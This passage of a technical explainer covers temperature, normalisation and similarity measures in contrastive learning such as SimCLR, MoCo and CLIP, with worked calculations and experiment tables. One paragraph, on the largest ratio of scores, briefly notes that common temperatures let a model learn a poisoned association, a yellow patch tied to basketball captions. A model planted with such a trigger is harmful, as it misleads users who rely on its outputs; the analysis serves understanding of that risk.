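| τ | Positive's probability | Loss | Largest gap in s/τ | Largest ratio of scores |
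|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 | 7.32 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.0018 | 6.32 | 4 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 20 | 485 million |
| 0.07 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 28.6 | 2.6 trillion |

At τ = 1, the perfect encoder has a loss of 7.32 and random guessing has a loss of 8.32, so the loss barely distinguishes them.

Moving the negatives below 0 would not help much, since even if all of them were at −1, the probability at τ = 1 would be only 0.0018. They can't all be at −1 for every anchor, because each negative is also an anchor. The squared length of the sum of M unit vectors is M plus the sum of the similarities over all ordered pairs of different vectors. This can't be negative, so the average similarity between different vectors is at least −1/(M − 1), or about −0.0002 for 4,096 images.

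Rearranging the formula gives the largest temperature that allows a target probability. For p = 0.9 with 4,095 negatives, τ must be at most 0.095. MoCo, a contrastive method that keeps a store of past embeddings, uses 65,536 negatives, which lowers the limit to 0.075. Kim and Kim list its temperature as 0.07. For face recognition, Ranjan and colleagues multiplied their unit vectors by a constant that acts as 1/τ and derived a similar minimum for it. They found that a constant of 1 performed very poorly. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *NormFace*, had also found that training a softmax on cosines was harder than it looked.

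The last column of the table is e^(2/τ), the largest possible ratio between two candidates' scores exp(s/τ). The ideal score is proportional to the density ratio, so τ limits how much the modeled density ratios of two candidates can differ. In the earlier example, the fur crop's density ratio was 200 times the sky crop's, which an encoder can express only if τ is below 0.38. The 900-fold association between the yellow patch and basketball captions needs τ below 0.29, or below 0.15 if the unrelated captions have similarities near 0 instead of −1. The temperatures people use are easily low enough for a contrastive model to learn a poisoned association that strong.

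A very small temperature causes a different difficulty, which Kim and Kim illustrate with one positive at similarity C and one negative at −C. The gradient with respect to C has size

(2/τ) / (1 + e^(2C/τ))

At τ = 0.1 and C = 0.5, the gradient is 0.0009, so training has almost stopped while both similarities are still far from their ideal values. At τ = 1, the gradient is still 0.24 when C reaches 1 and neither similarity can improve. This example has only two candidates. With 4,095 negatives at −0.5, the gradient at τ = 0.1 would be 3.1, so a temperature that suits one batch size may be wrong for another.

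### The SimCLR experiment

Chen and colleagues tested normalisation and temperature together by training a ResNet-50 for 100 passes over ImageNet with batches of 4,096 images, varying only these two settings. The table gives the linear evaluation accuracy, the accuracy on the matching task and the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which measures how spread out they are.

| τ | Normalised? | Linear evaluation | Matching accuracy | Entropy |
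|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Yes | 59.7% | 90.5% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | Yes | 64.4% | 87.8% | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 60.7% | 68.2% | 8.2 |
| 1 | Yes | 58.0% | 59.1% | 8.3 |
| 10 | No | 57.2% | 91.7% | 0.5 |
| 100 | No | 57.0% | 92.1% | 0.5 |

A uniform distribution over the task's 4,096 candidates has an entropy of ln 4,096, or 8.32. The entropy at τ = 1 was close to this, so the probabilities were almost uniform, as the calculation above predicts. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of the candidates that share most of the probability: about 4,000 at τ = 1, 90 at τ = 0.1 and fewer than 3 at τ = 0.05.

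Without normalisation, the networks evidently grew vectors long enough to cancel the temperature, which is why τ = 10 and τ = 100 gave nearly the same results. Dividing by 100 should have made the softmax nearly flat, but its entropy was 0.5, the lowest in the table. For two scores to differ by 10 after that division, the dot products must differ by 1,000, which requires vectors at least 22 long.

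These two networks were the best at matching and the worst in linear evaluation. The normalised run at τ = 0.05 shows a similar pattern, with sharp probabilities, good matching and weaker embeddings. Plausibly, a network that can set its own embedding lengths ends up with an effective temperature that is too small.

Normalisation alone accounts for little of the difference. At τ = 1, the normalised network beat the unnormalised ones by about one point, while the right temperature added another 6.4 points. The experiment was small, with one network, one data set, short training and no unnormalised run at a temperature below 10. Still, *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites several later results that also favour normalising.

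### Information in the length

Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* that the lengths of embedding vectors after training are meaningful, even though a vector's length has no effect on its cosine similarities.

Stretching a vector doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the vector, and by Pythagoras each update makes the vector longer. The gradient that pulls a positive pair together has size sin φ / ‖z‖, where φ is the angle between the two embeddings, so longer vectors get smaller gradients. At the same angle φ, a vector of length 10 gets a tenth of the gradient that a vector of length 1 gets, and a step of a given size turns it only about a tenth as far. It therefore turns about 100 times more slowly.

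Inputs that resemble many training examples get more of these updates and should end up with longer vectors. Draganov and colleagues saw this in simulations and then in SimCLR and SimSiam networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. New CIFAR-10 images had slightly shorter vectors than the training images, and images from CIFAR-100, which has other categories, had much shorter ones. Images with longer vectors were also easier to classify from their nearest neighbours. About 50 people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, and they agreed more on images with longer vectors. Length seems to measure the network's confidence. Ranjan and colleagues had earlier seen a similar pattern in face recognition, where better-quality photographs had longer vectors.

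Draganov and colleagues also tried to reduce the slowdown. One method divides all the network's weights by a constant before training, so that the embeddings start short. For SimCLR on CIFAR-10, this raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 85.2% to 87.0%. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.1% when some categories were much rarer than others, and from 42.6% to 61.6% on an unbalanced set of flower photographs. Another method multiplies each gradient by the vector's length to cancel the effect. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 51.9% to 54.0% but failed to converge with SimSiam. In real training the vectors do not always grow longer, because all inputs share the same weights and because weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks them.

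These results are compatible with using cosine in the loss, since one can compare directions during training and measure lengths afterwards. A stronger objection is that the similarity score itself should use length. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, tested this by training text-search models with InfoNCE and normalising the query, the document, both or neither. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it ranked relevant documents in its top ten results.

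For Contriever, a model already pretrained for search, cosine did worse than the alternatives on unfamiliar material. On BEIR, a collection of varied search tasks, cosine scored 41.0, the plain dot product 43.5, and normalising only the query 44.0. On BRIGHT, where finding the right document takes reasoning, the scores were 7.4, 12.5 and 12.7 respectively. The paper's headline gain of 72% is the rise from 7.4 to 12.7, which starts from a very low base. On tests similar to the training data, the scores differed by about a point or less.

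The dot product did much worse than cosine when the model had no earlier search training. On a standard web-search test, it scored 14.9 against cosine's 54.4 when training started from a general language model, and 24.6 against 38.3 when it started from random weights. Cosine was also about as good as the dot product or better for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and clearly better for CLIP-style training. The normalised CLIP-style model picked the right caption for an image 38.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the unnormalised model, even when the latter was scored by the dot product.

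Feng and Watanabe explain the pattern by whether the two sides of a comparison are interchangeable. Search only ranks documents for a query, so a document's length can usefully carry information, such as how specific the document is. A query's length multiplies all its scores equally and can't change the ranking, but during training it acts like a temperature of τ/‖q‖ for that query. SimCLR and CLIP use each side as the anchor in turn, so Feng and Watanabe predict cosine similarity for both.

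### Can cosine similarity be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) make a more basic criticism in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*. They studied recommender systems that give each user and item an embedding and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. Training determines these dot products, but under one common form of regularisation, many different sets of embeddings produce the same dot products.

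Suppose two films have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), with cosine similarity 0, and a user has the embedding (3, 2). The user's dot-product scores for the films are 5 and 1. Multiplying the films' first coordinate by 3 and dividing the user's by 3 changes the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (1, 2). The scores are still 5 and 1, but the films' cosine similarity is now 0.8. Dividing the films' first coordinate by 3 and multiplying the user's by 3 instead gives a cosine similarity of −0.8. All three versions make identical predictions for every user, so the training objective does not determine whether the films are alike.

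Steck and colleagues showed that, in an extreme case, a valid choice of scaling makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. On simulated data with 1,000 items in five groups, reasonable choices of scaling gave very different patterns of item similarity. Penalising the user and item embeddings separately instead gives a unique answer, though not necessarily a good one. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse. They suggest training on cosine similarity itself as one solution.

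*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) builds a reply on that solution. If normalisation is part of training, as in SimCLR and CLIP, rescaling a coordinate changes the scores and therefore the loss. Normalising after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected the directions. This distinction between normalising during and after training is right, but the proof has a gap because it constrains only the items. If the two films above are scaled to length one, stretching one coordinate and shrinking the other can keep both at length one while changing their cosine from 0 to 0.5. This is no longer possible once there are enough items pointing in varied directions.

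Zhao and Li (2026) show in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* that when both sides are normalised, only rotations (including reflections) applied to both sides together always leave the scores unchanged. Rotations preserve every angle, so the similarity between two images, or between two captions, is also well defined. The individual coordinates are still arbitrary. Zhao and Li found that the same coordinate meant different things in separately trained CLIP models, and that a single rotation aligned their embeddings.

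This resolves the problem for the vectors that enter the loss, but not for SimCLR's *h*, which people often compare by cosine similarity after discarding the head. The head's first layer can undo any rescaling of *h*, so in principle the loss allows the same freedom to rescale that Steck and colleagues described. Linear evaluation is less affected because its classifier can also learn to undo the rescaling.

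### When other measures do better

Cosine similarity can be well defined and still be a poor measure of how close two meanings are. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words*, compared 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning. Each doubling of a word's frequency was associated with a drop of about 0.01 in cosine similarity, so a word 1,000 times as common as another would score about 0.1 lower for uses equally close in meaning.

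In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders to find when cosine fails. On the ten encoders whose embeddings varied fairly evenly across coordinates, the best alternative to cosine improved the correlation with human labels by only 0.001 on average. On the nine where one coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, the best alternative improved it by 0.055. The best measures on those nine limit the influence of a few large coordinates, for example by comparing only the coordinates' rank order. The gain remained after normalisation, so vector length did not cause it. Removing the dominant directions restored most of cosine's accuracy and nearly eliminated the other measures' advantage.

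Most of the encoders with well-spread embeddings were trained contrastively, but E5-Mistral, which was trained on cosine similarity, had crowded embeddings. A cosine objective alone evidently does not guarantee a good spread.

*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) proposes a replacement based on sorted coordinates. Cosine reaches 1 only when two vectors point in the same direction, whereas this measure reaches 1 whenever their coordinates rank in the same order. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 30) have a cosine of 0.84 but score 1 on the new measure. It matched human judgements of sentence similarity better than cosine across 11 models. However, Zhao and Li's result implies a weakness in any measure that depends on coordinate order when embeddings are trained with NT-Xent. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves the loss and every cosine unchanged but can reorder the coordinates, so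 the measure could rate different sentences as alike in two equally good solutions.

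## How temperature divides the push among negatives

Temperature limits how far apart two scores can be and determines which negatives influence the encoder most. Both effects appear in the gradient of the loss, the rate at which the loss changes with each similarity.

### Pull and push

For one anchor, the loss is

L = −s₊/τ + log Σ_k exp(s_k/τ)

where the sum runs over all N candidates. A negative's similarity s_j appears only in the second term. The derivative of a logarithm of a sum is the derivative of the sum divided by the sum, which here is the negative's softmax probability p_j divided by τ. The positive's similarity appears in both terms, and P is its probability:

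∂L/∂s_j = p_j/τ

∂L/∂s₊ = −1/τ + P/τ = −(1 − P)/τ

Given the signs of these gradients, training raises the positive's similarity and lowers every negative's. The pull is the size of the positive's gradient, and the push on a negative is the size of that negative's gradient. The N probabilities add up to one, so the pushes add up to (1 − P)/τ, which equals the pull. The two must balance because adding the same constant to every similarity leaves the loss unchanged.

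Dividing one negative's push by the total gives its share:

r_j = exp(s_j/τ) / Σ_neg exp(s_k/τ)

The positive's similarity affects the size of the total push, but it does not appear in this formula, so it does not affect how the push divides among the negatives. Wang and Liu derived these shares in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) and called the loss "hardness-aware" because a negative closer to the anchor always gets a larger share.

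The earlier worked example had a positive at similarity 0.8 and negatives at 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 and −0.2. The table shows how the push divides among the negatives at three temperatures.

| | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the negative at 0.7 | 39% | 54% | 98% |
| Share of the negative at 0.3 | 26% | 24% | 1.8% |
| Share of the negative at 0.0 | 19% | 13% | 0.09% |
| Share of the negative at −0.2 | 16% | 9% | 0.01% |
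| Positive's probability, P | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Total push, (1 − P)/τ | 0.70 | 1.21 | 2.73 |

Lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 makes the push on the hardest negative about ten times stronger, from 0.27 to 2.68, and almost removes the push on the easiest one.

When the positive already ranks first, the total push eventually shrinks as τ falls, as in Kim and Kim's two-candidate example. Here it drops to 2.38 at τ = 0.05, 0.33 at τ = 0.02 and 0.005 at τ = 0.01. If a negative outranked the positive, the total would approach 1/τ and grow without limit.

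With only four negatives, the hardest one gets a larger share of the push than it would in a real batch, where the small contributions of thousands of easy negatives can add up. Suppose one negative has similarity 0.7 and 4,094 others have similarity 0. The hard negative gets 0.8% of the push at τ = 0.2, 21% at τ = 0.1 and 84% at τ = 0.07. Its share equals that of all the others combined at about τ = 0.084.

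Because the similarity is divided by the temperature inside an exponential, small changes in temperature can have a large effect. Doubling a negative's weight in the sum is equivalent to raising its similarity by τ ln 2, which is only 0.07 at τ = 0.1. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) uses this to argue for giving each negative its own temperature, since a weight outside the exponent would have little effect compared with scaling the similarities. Its method sets a lower temperature for negatives that probably come from the same domain as the anchor, so that they get a larger share of the push.

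### What happens to the embeddings

The gradient with respect to the anchor's embedding z gives a geometric picture of the same result. In Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning*, it takes the form

∂L/∂z = −((1 − P)/τ) (z₊ − Σ_neg r_j z_j)

Training moves the anchor towards its positive and away from an average of the negatives, each weighted by its share of the push. This average is close to the nearest negative at a low temperature and to the centre of the batch at a high one.

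Since the embeddings lie on a sphere, only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the anchor z turns it. For a negative at angle φ from the anchor, with similarity s = cos φ, that part is proportional to exp(s/τ) sin φ. A negative that coincides with the anchor therefore has the largest share of the push but doesn't turn the anchor. The negative that turns the anchor most has a similarity of about 0.95 at τ = 0.1 and about 0.62 at τ = 1.

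In SimCLR, every view is an anchor and also a negative for other anchors. Manna, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) derive the resulting gradient in *Dynamically Scaled Temperature in Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* and find that the push between two embeddings depends on the sum of two probabilities, one computed with each embedding as the anchor. A view that is already easy to match with its positive can therefore still be pushed strongly if it is a hard negative for another anchor. In MoCo, the stored embeddings receive no gradient, so the push moves only the anchor.

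### The two limits of τ

As τ approaches zero, the loss reduces to something much simpler. In the form

L = log( 1 + Σ_neg exp((s_j − s₊)/τ) )

every negative with a lower similarity than the positive contributes a term that vanishes. Among the rest, the term for the largest similarity, s_max, outgrows all the others. What remains is

L ≈ max(0, s_max − s₊)/τ

which is the triplet loss with a margin of zero, applied to the nearest negative only. If the positive in the worked example were at 0.6 instead of 0.8, the gap would be 0.1. The approximation gives 1 at τ = 0.1, where the true loss is 1.33, and 10 at τ = 0.01, where the true loss is 10.00.

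A constant encoder minimizes this limiting loss, because it gives every candidate the same similarity and so makes s_max − s₊ zero. Wang and Liu trained a model on this loss and found that it learned nothing useful. With NT-Xent at any fixed temperature, a constant encoder's loss is log N, which is above the minimum.

A low temperature can cause problems even when it is well above zero. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, point out that when some negative stays more similar to the anchor than the positive is, the loss can fall without any change in the ranking. Moving all the similarities halfway towards their mean halves the gap between that negative and the positive, and so halves the loss. They trained two separate encoders, as in CLIP, on images of handwritten digits. The encoders started with identical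 weights, and each received one view of every image. At τ = 0.01 their outputs moved into separate regions, and a linear classifier could tell which encoder had produced an embedding 100% of the time. The separation shrank as the temperature rose, and above about τ = 0.09 the classifier did no better than chance. Since the encoders started out identical and saw the same kind of data, the loss itself must have caused the separation. SimCLR has one shared encoder, which makes this kind of separation much harder.

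At the other extreme, when τ is very large, every s/τ is close to zero and exp(s/τ) is approximately 1 + s/τ. Substituting this and using log(1 + x) ≈ x gives

L ≈ log N − ((N − 1)/N) (s₊ − s̄)/τ

where s̄ is the plain average of the negatives' similarities. Each negative gets the same push, 1/(Nτ), however close it is to the anchor. In the worked example s̄ is 0.2, and at τ = 10 the approximation gives 1.561 against a true loss of 1.562.

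This amounts to training on the equal-push loss that Wang and Liu call the simple contrastive loss:

L_simple = −s₊ + λ Σ_neg s_j

with λ a constant weight. It also has a bad solution, though a less obvious one than collapse. The sum of the similarities over all pairs in a batch depends only on the length of the sum of the embeddings, as the earlier argument about average similarity showed. An encoder that sends half the images to one point on the sphere and the other half to the opposite point makes that sum zero. Its positive pairs also coincide, so it reaches the lowest possible equal-push loss while separating the images into just two groups. NT-Xent penalises this encoder heavily. With 4,096 images, each positive shares its point with 4,094 negatives, so at τ = 0.1 the loss is about 8.3, not far below a constant encoder's 9.0.

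### Why a higher temperature always spreads the push

Between the limits, the shares even out steadily as τ rises. Their entropy, H = −Σ r_j log r_j, measures how even they are. It is zero when one negative gets the whole push and log(N − 1) when all shares are equal.

Let Z be the sum of exp(s_j/τ) over the negatives, and let ⟨s⟩ be the average similarity weighted by the shares. Since log r_j = s_j/τ − log Z, the entropy is

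H = log Z − ⟨s⟩/τ

Differentiating with respect to τ, the first term gives −⟨s⟩/τ². The second gives ⟨s⟩/τ² minus 1/τ times the rate of change of ⟨s⟩, and the two ⟨s⟩/τ² terms cancel. A higher temperature shifts weight from the more similar negatives to the less similar ones, so ⟨s⟩ falls, at a rate of Var(s)/τ², where Var(s) is the variance of the similarities under the same weights. Therefore

dH/dτ = Var(s)/τ³

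A variance is never negative, so the entropy never falls as τ rises. It stays constant only if all the negatives are equally similar to the anchor. Wang and Liu's proof uses the Cauchy inequality, which here is equivalent to the variance being nonnegative.

In the worked example, the entropy is 1.33 at τ = 1, 1.16 at τ = 0.5 and 0.10 at τ = 0.1. By the same rough conversion as before, about 3.8, 3.2 and 1.1 of the four negatives share the push.

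The formula for the shares and the name "temperature" both come from physics. The probability that a system in contact with its surroundings is in a given state falls exponentially with the state's energy divided by the temperature, so a cold system settles into its lowest-energy states. *Asymptotic and Finite-Time Guarantees for Langevin-Based Temperature Annealing in InfoNCE* (2026) makes the correspondence explicit by treating the negative of a candidate's similarity as its energy.

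### Replacing the softmax

If the softmax loss works because it concentrates the push on hard negatives, then removing that concentration should lower accuracy, and restoring it by other means should raise it again. Wang and Liu tested both predictions by training encoders on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and ImageNet-100 (a 100-category subset of ImageNet). They trained for 200 passes over each data set, used a store of past embeddings as negatives, and measured linear evaluation accuracy. They compared the softmax loss at τ = 0.3, the equal-push loss, and the equal-push loss applied to only the 4,095 stored embeddings nearest to each anchor.

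| Data set | Softmax, τ = 0.3 | Equal push | Equal push, nearest negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.27% | 74.83% | 84.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.44% | 39.31% | 55.71% |
| SVHN | 95.47% | 70.83% | 94.99% |
| ImageNet-100 | 75.10% | 48.09% | 74.31% |

Equal push on all negatives lost between 8 and 27 points, and limiting it to the nearest negatives recovered nearly all of them. The embeddings also changed as the two-point example suggests. On CIFAR-10, a measure of how evenly the embeddings spread over the sphere was 3.60 for the softmax, 1.68 for equal push on all negatives, and 3.85 for equal push on only the nearest.

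Selecting the nearest negatives can make up for a poorly chosen temperature. At τ = 1, the ordinary softmax loss scored 48.33% on CIFAR-100, and the same loss with only the nearest negatives in its denominator scored 56.77%. So the exact exponential form seems to matter less than favouring close negatives in some way.

Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, kept the softmax and removed negatives according to their difficulty. They trained a ResNet-50 for 200 passes over ImageNet with MoCo v2, an improved version of MoCo, and ranked each anchor's negatives at every step. Training on only the hardest 5% lowered linear evaluation accuracy by about 0.7 points. Training on only the next 5% lowered it by 15 points, and training on only the 5% after that lowered it by 47 points.

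The easy negatives still helped when the hardest were missing. Training on the easiest 95% lowered the score by only about 5 points, compared with 15 for training on the second-hardest group alone, so the easiest 90% must have made up the difference. This fits the arithmetic, since thousands of easy negatives can together add a meaningful push even though each one pushes much less than a hard negative.

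Very hard negatives can also do harm. At τ = 0.07, removing the hardest 0.1% of negatives raised accuracy from 64.78% to 66.25%. At τ = 0.2, accuracy rose only from 67.48% to 67.64%, which is within the variation between runs. A lower temperature gives those few negatives a larger share of the push, so any harm they do is greater. Cai and colleagues traced the harm to negatives from the anchor's own category.

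### How much to push, and where

The softmax divides the push unevenly among negatives and also gives each anchor a different total push, because 1 − P is large for anchors that are hard to match and small for easy ones. The equal-push loss removes both kinds of unevenness, so Wang and Liu's results don't show which one matters.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Temperature Helps Contrastive Learning Without Many Negative Samples*, separated the two by using one temperature for the shares r_j and another for each anchor's factor 1 − P. They left out the constant 1/τ, which has the same effect as changing the learning rate. The linear evaluation results on CIFAR-100 were as follows.

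| τ for the shares | τ for the total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 49.52% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 54.11% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 31.28% |
| 1 | 1 | 32.09% |

Flattening the shares made the results 18 to 22 points worse, while flattening the totals improved them, by 4.6 points when the shares were sharp. The benefit of the softmax in this experiment therefore came from how it divides the push among each anchor's negatives, and the extra weight on hard anchors hurt. Zhang and colleagues found that such weighting also hurts methods without negatives. SimSiam normally treats all anchors equally, and its accuracy fell from 51.78% to 39.18% when they multiplied its loss by a similar weight.

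The result also helps explain why contrastive methods often need many negatives. Suppose one anchor has its positive at 0.8 and another has its positive at 0.5, with every negative at 0 and τ = 0.1. With 256 negatives, 1 − P is 0.08 for the first anchor and 0.63 for the second, so the second gets eight times the pull. With 65,536 negatives, the values are 0.96 and 0.998, and the difference almost disappears. Huang and colleagues proved that, in general, 1 − P approaches 1 as the number of negatives grows. They also showed that it approaches (N − 1)/N as τ grows, which is why a separate high temperature can replace a large store of negatives. Their remedy is to divide each anchor's loss by 1 − P.

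### SimCLR's comparison of losses

Chen and colleagues compared NT-Xent with two other losses that use negatives, the triplet loss and a logistic loss (also known as the two-way noise-contrastive loss). All three used cosine similarity, and the logistic loss, like NT-Xent, had a temperature. The table gives their ImageNet linear evaluation accuracy.

| Loss | All negatives | Semi-hard negatives only |
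|---|---|---|
| Triplet (margin) | 50.9% | 57.5% |
| Logistic | 51.6% | 57.9% |
| NT-Xent | 63.9% | not needed |

Semi-hard mining keeps the negatives that are closest to the anchor and within the margin, but still farther away than the positive.

The gradients show why the other two losses benefit from mining. In the triplet loss, every negative that violates the margin gets the same push, so with a margin of 0.6, the negatives at 0.7 and 0.3 in the worked example would count equally. The logistic loss pushes harder on closer negatives but treats each one separately. At τ = 0.1, the four pushes are in proportion to 0.999, 0.953, 0.5 and 0.119, so the hardest negative gets 39% of the total, compared with 98% under NT-Xent. The pull on the positive is 0.0003 on the same scale, far too small to balance them.

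To make the comparison fair, Chen and colleagues tried five learning rates for each of the other losses, along with four margins or four temperatures. They also drew negatives from only one of the two views, which slightly lowers accuracy for every loss.

Semi-hard mining closed about half of the gap to NT-Xent, which is weaker support for the hardness explanation than Wang and Liu's near-complete recovery. The selection rules may account for the difference. Semi-hard mining discards any negative closer to the anchor than the positive is, while Wang and Liu's rule keeps these negatives, which most need correcting. Neither study tested the other's rule, so this account of the difference is a guess.

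### Losses with no weighting of negatives

*Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020), a follow-up by SimCLR's first author, weakens the case for the softmax itself. It replaces the negative term with one that doesn't compare pairs. The new term projects the batch of embeddings onto random directions, sorts the values along each direction, and penalises their distance from sorted samples from a chosen distribution, such as a normal. The positive term still pulls the two views together.

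On ImageNet, with SimCLR's usual two-layer head, 800 epochs and batches of 2,048 images, NT-Xent scored 70.1% and the three versions of the new loss scored between 69.0% and 69.8%. With a three-layer head, NT-Xent scored 71.3% and the others between 70.9% and 71.1%. These small differences suggest that the softmax's particular weighting is not essential. But the new loss, like the softmax and unlike equal push, controls the whole distribution of the embeddings, so it would penalise an encoder that put every image at one of two opposite points.

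The same paper also separated two roles that τ plays in NT-Xent. Multiplying the loss by τ gives

τL = −s₊ + τ log Σ_k exp(s_k/τ)

Here the τ inside the exponential sets the shares, while the τ in front of the logarithm sets how strongly the second term counts against the first. Chen, Luo and Li replaced the τ in front with a separate weight λ. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.1, this version scored 70.2% in the same ImageNet test with the two-layer head, as good as ordinary NT-Xent at τ = 0.2. The shares are fairly flat at τ = 1, but the pull on the positive is at least nine times the total push. Evidently the push doesn't have to be divided sharply if the total is weak enough.

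Even with the flatter weighting at τ = 1, a negative at similarity 1 gets 7.4 times the push of one at −1, which is enough to rule out the two-point solution. The logarithm of the average of exp(s/τ) is 0.43 for embeddings at two opposite points and about 0.004 for embeddings spread evenly over a sphere in 128 dimensions. Under equal push, the corresponding term is the average similarity, which is zero in both cases.

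This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' 32% at τ = 1, but their loss always keeps the pull equal to the total push, and they trained on CIFAR-100 with far fewer negatives. Most likely, concentrating the push on the closest negatives matters a lot when pull and push have to balance, and much less when a separate weight makes the pull stronger than the push.

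## Pulling pairs together and spreading the rest apart

Chen, Luo and Li's replacement loss pulled positive pairs together, matched the whole batch to a chosen distribution, and worked almost as well as the softmax. Wang and Isola gave a reason to expect this by proving that InfoNCE itself, with very many negatives, pulls positive pairs together and spreads embeddings evenly. They called these two properties alignment and uniformity.

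Alignment is how close the embeddings of a positive pair lie. Wang and Isola measure it by the average distance between them:

L_align = E_pairs[ ‖z − z₊‖^α ]

The exponent α is usually 2. Squared distance on the unit sphere is 2 − 2s, so with α = 2 the measure is 0 when every pair coincides and 0.4 when pairs have an average similarity of 0.8.

Uniformity is how evenly the embeddings cover the sphere. To measure it, draw two inputs independently and call their embeddings z and z′:

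L_uniform = log E[ exp(−t ‖z − z′‖²) ]

The constant t is positive and often set to 2. At that value, two identical embeddings add 1 to the average, two at right angles 0.018, and two opposite ones 0.0003. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Arrangement of the embeddings | L_uniform at t = 2 |
|---|---|
| All at one point | 0 |
| Half at one point, half opposite | −0.69 |
| Even around a circle | −1.58 |
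| Even over the sphere in 128 dimensions | −3.94 |

The lowest possible value approaches −2t, here −4, as the dimension grows, because random directions in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. The equal-push loss uses the average similarity, which is zero for the last three arrangements, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

### The loss with very many negatives

Suppose there are M negatives, so N = M + 1. The sum in the denominator grows with M, and the loss therefore grows like log M whatever the encoder does. Subtracting log M is the same as dividing by M inside the logarithm:

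L − log M = E[ −s₊/τ + log( exp(s₊/τ)/M + (1/M) Σ_neg exp(s_j/τ) ) ]

The positive's term inside the logarithm is at most e^(1/τ)/M, so it vanishes as M grows. The other term is an average over M independent random draws. Like the average of many dice rolls, it settles at its expected value. The loss also averages the logarithm over all anchors, and a few extreme anchors could in principle spoil the result. They can't here, because cosine similarity keeps every exponential between e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ). The limit is therefore

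L − log M → −E[s₊]/τ + E_z[ log E_z′[ exp(s(z, z′)/τ) ] ]

An average of M draws typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to 1/√M. Wang and Isola show that the whole loss approaches its limit at the same rate, so using four times as many negatives halves the error.

The first term depends only on positive pairs and is lowest when every pair coincides, which Wang and Isola call perfect alignment. The second term, the spreading term, is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly. Their proof uses the average of exp(s/τ) between one embedding and all the others, which measures how crowded its neighbourhood is. In the best arrangement, this average is the same wherever there are embeddings, so taking the logarithm before or after averaging over anchors gives the same number. The spreading term then equals L_uniform with t = 1/(2τ), plus a constant, so t = 2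 corresponds to τ = 0.25 and t = 5 to τ = 0.1. Only a perfectly even spread minimises this kind of average, by a known theorem.

Alignment is a stricter requirement on a positive pair than high mutual information, because the two embeddings must be close, not just predictable from each other.

The limit is a rough guide to real training at low temperatures. Suppose the positive has similarity 1, all negatives have similarity 0, and τ = 0.1. The positive's exponential is then 22,026 and each negative's is 1. With SimCLR's 8,190 negatives, the positive's term in the denominator, which becomes negligible in the limit, is still 2.7 times as large as the sum of the negatives' terms. With MoCo's 65,536, it is a third as large. Wang and Isola also proved, without taking the limit, that if some encoder is both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, it minimises the loss even with a single negative.

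No encoder can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform on a finite data set. Perfect alignment sends every augmented copy of an image to the same point, so ImageNet's 1.28 million training images occupy at most 1.28 million points, while a perfectly uniform distribution covers the whole surface of the sphere. Perfect uniformity may also be impossible if the inputs vary in fewer ways than the sphere has dimensions. In practice, training balances the two properties.

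### Testing the two properties

Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on STL-10, a set of small photographs, using weighted combinations of the contrastive loss, L_align and L_uniform. They varied the temperature, α, t, the batch size, the embedding dimension and the length of training. The encoders that scored well on both L_align and L_uniform also produced the best embeddings for classifying images. The same pattern appeared in 64 encoders for estimating depth in indoor scenes, 45 encoders for ImageNet-100 and 108 sentence encoders trained on BookCorpus.

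They also asked whether the two terms could replace the contrastive loss. The table compares the best encoder trained with the contrastive loss alone with the best one trained with only L_align and L_uniform.

| Task | Contrastive loss | Two terms |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| ImageNet-100, MoCo | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| Full ImageNet, MoCo v2 | 67.5% | 67.69% |
| BookCorpus, film reviews | 77.51% | 73.76% |
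| BookCorpus, product reviews | 83.86% | 80.95% |

The gains on images are small apart from ImageNet-100. On full ImageNet, the gain is only about 0.2 points, compared with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. The depth results were a tie, with slightly lower error at one network layer and slightly higher error at another. The two-term loss also has more settings to tune than a single temperature, so there are more chances to find a good configuration.

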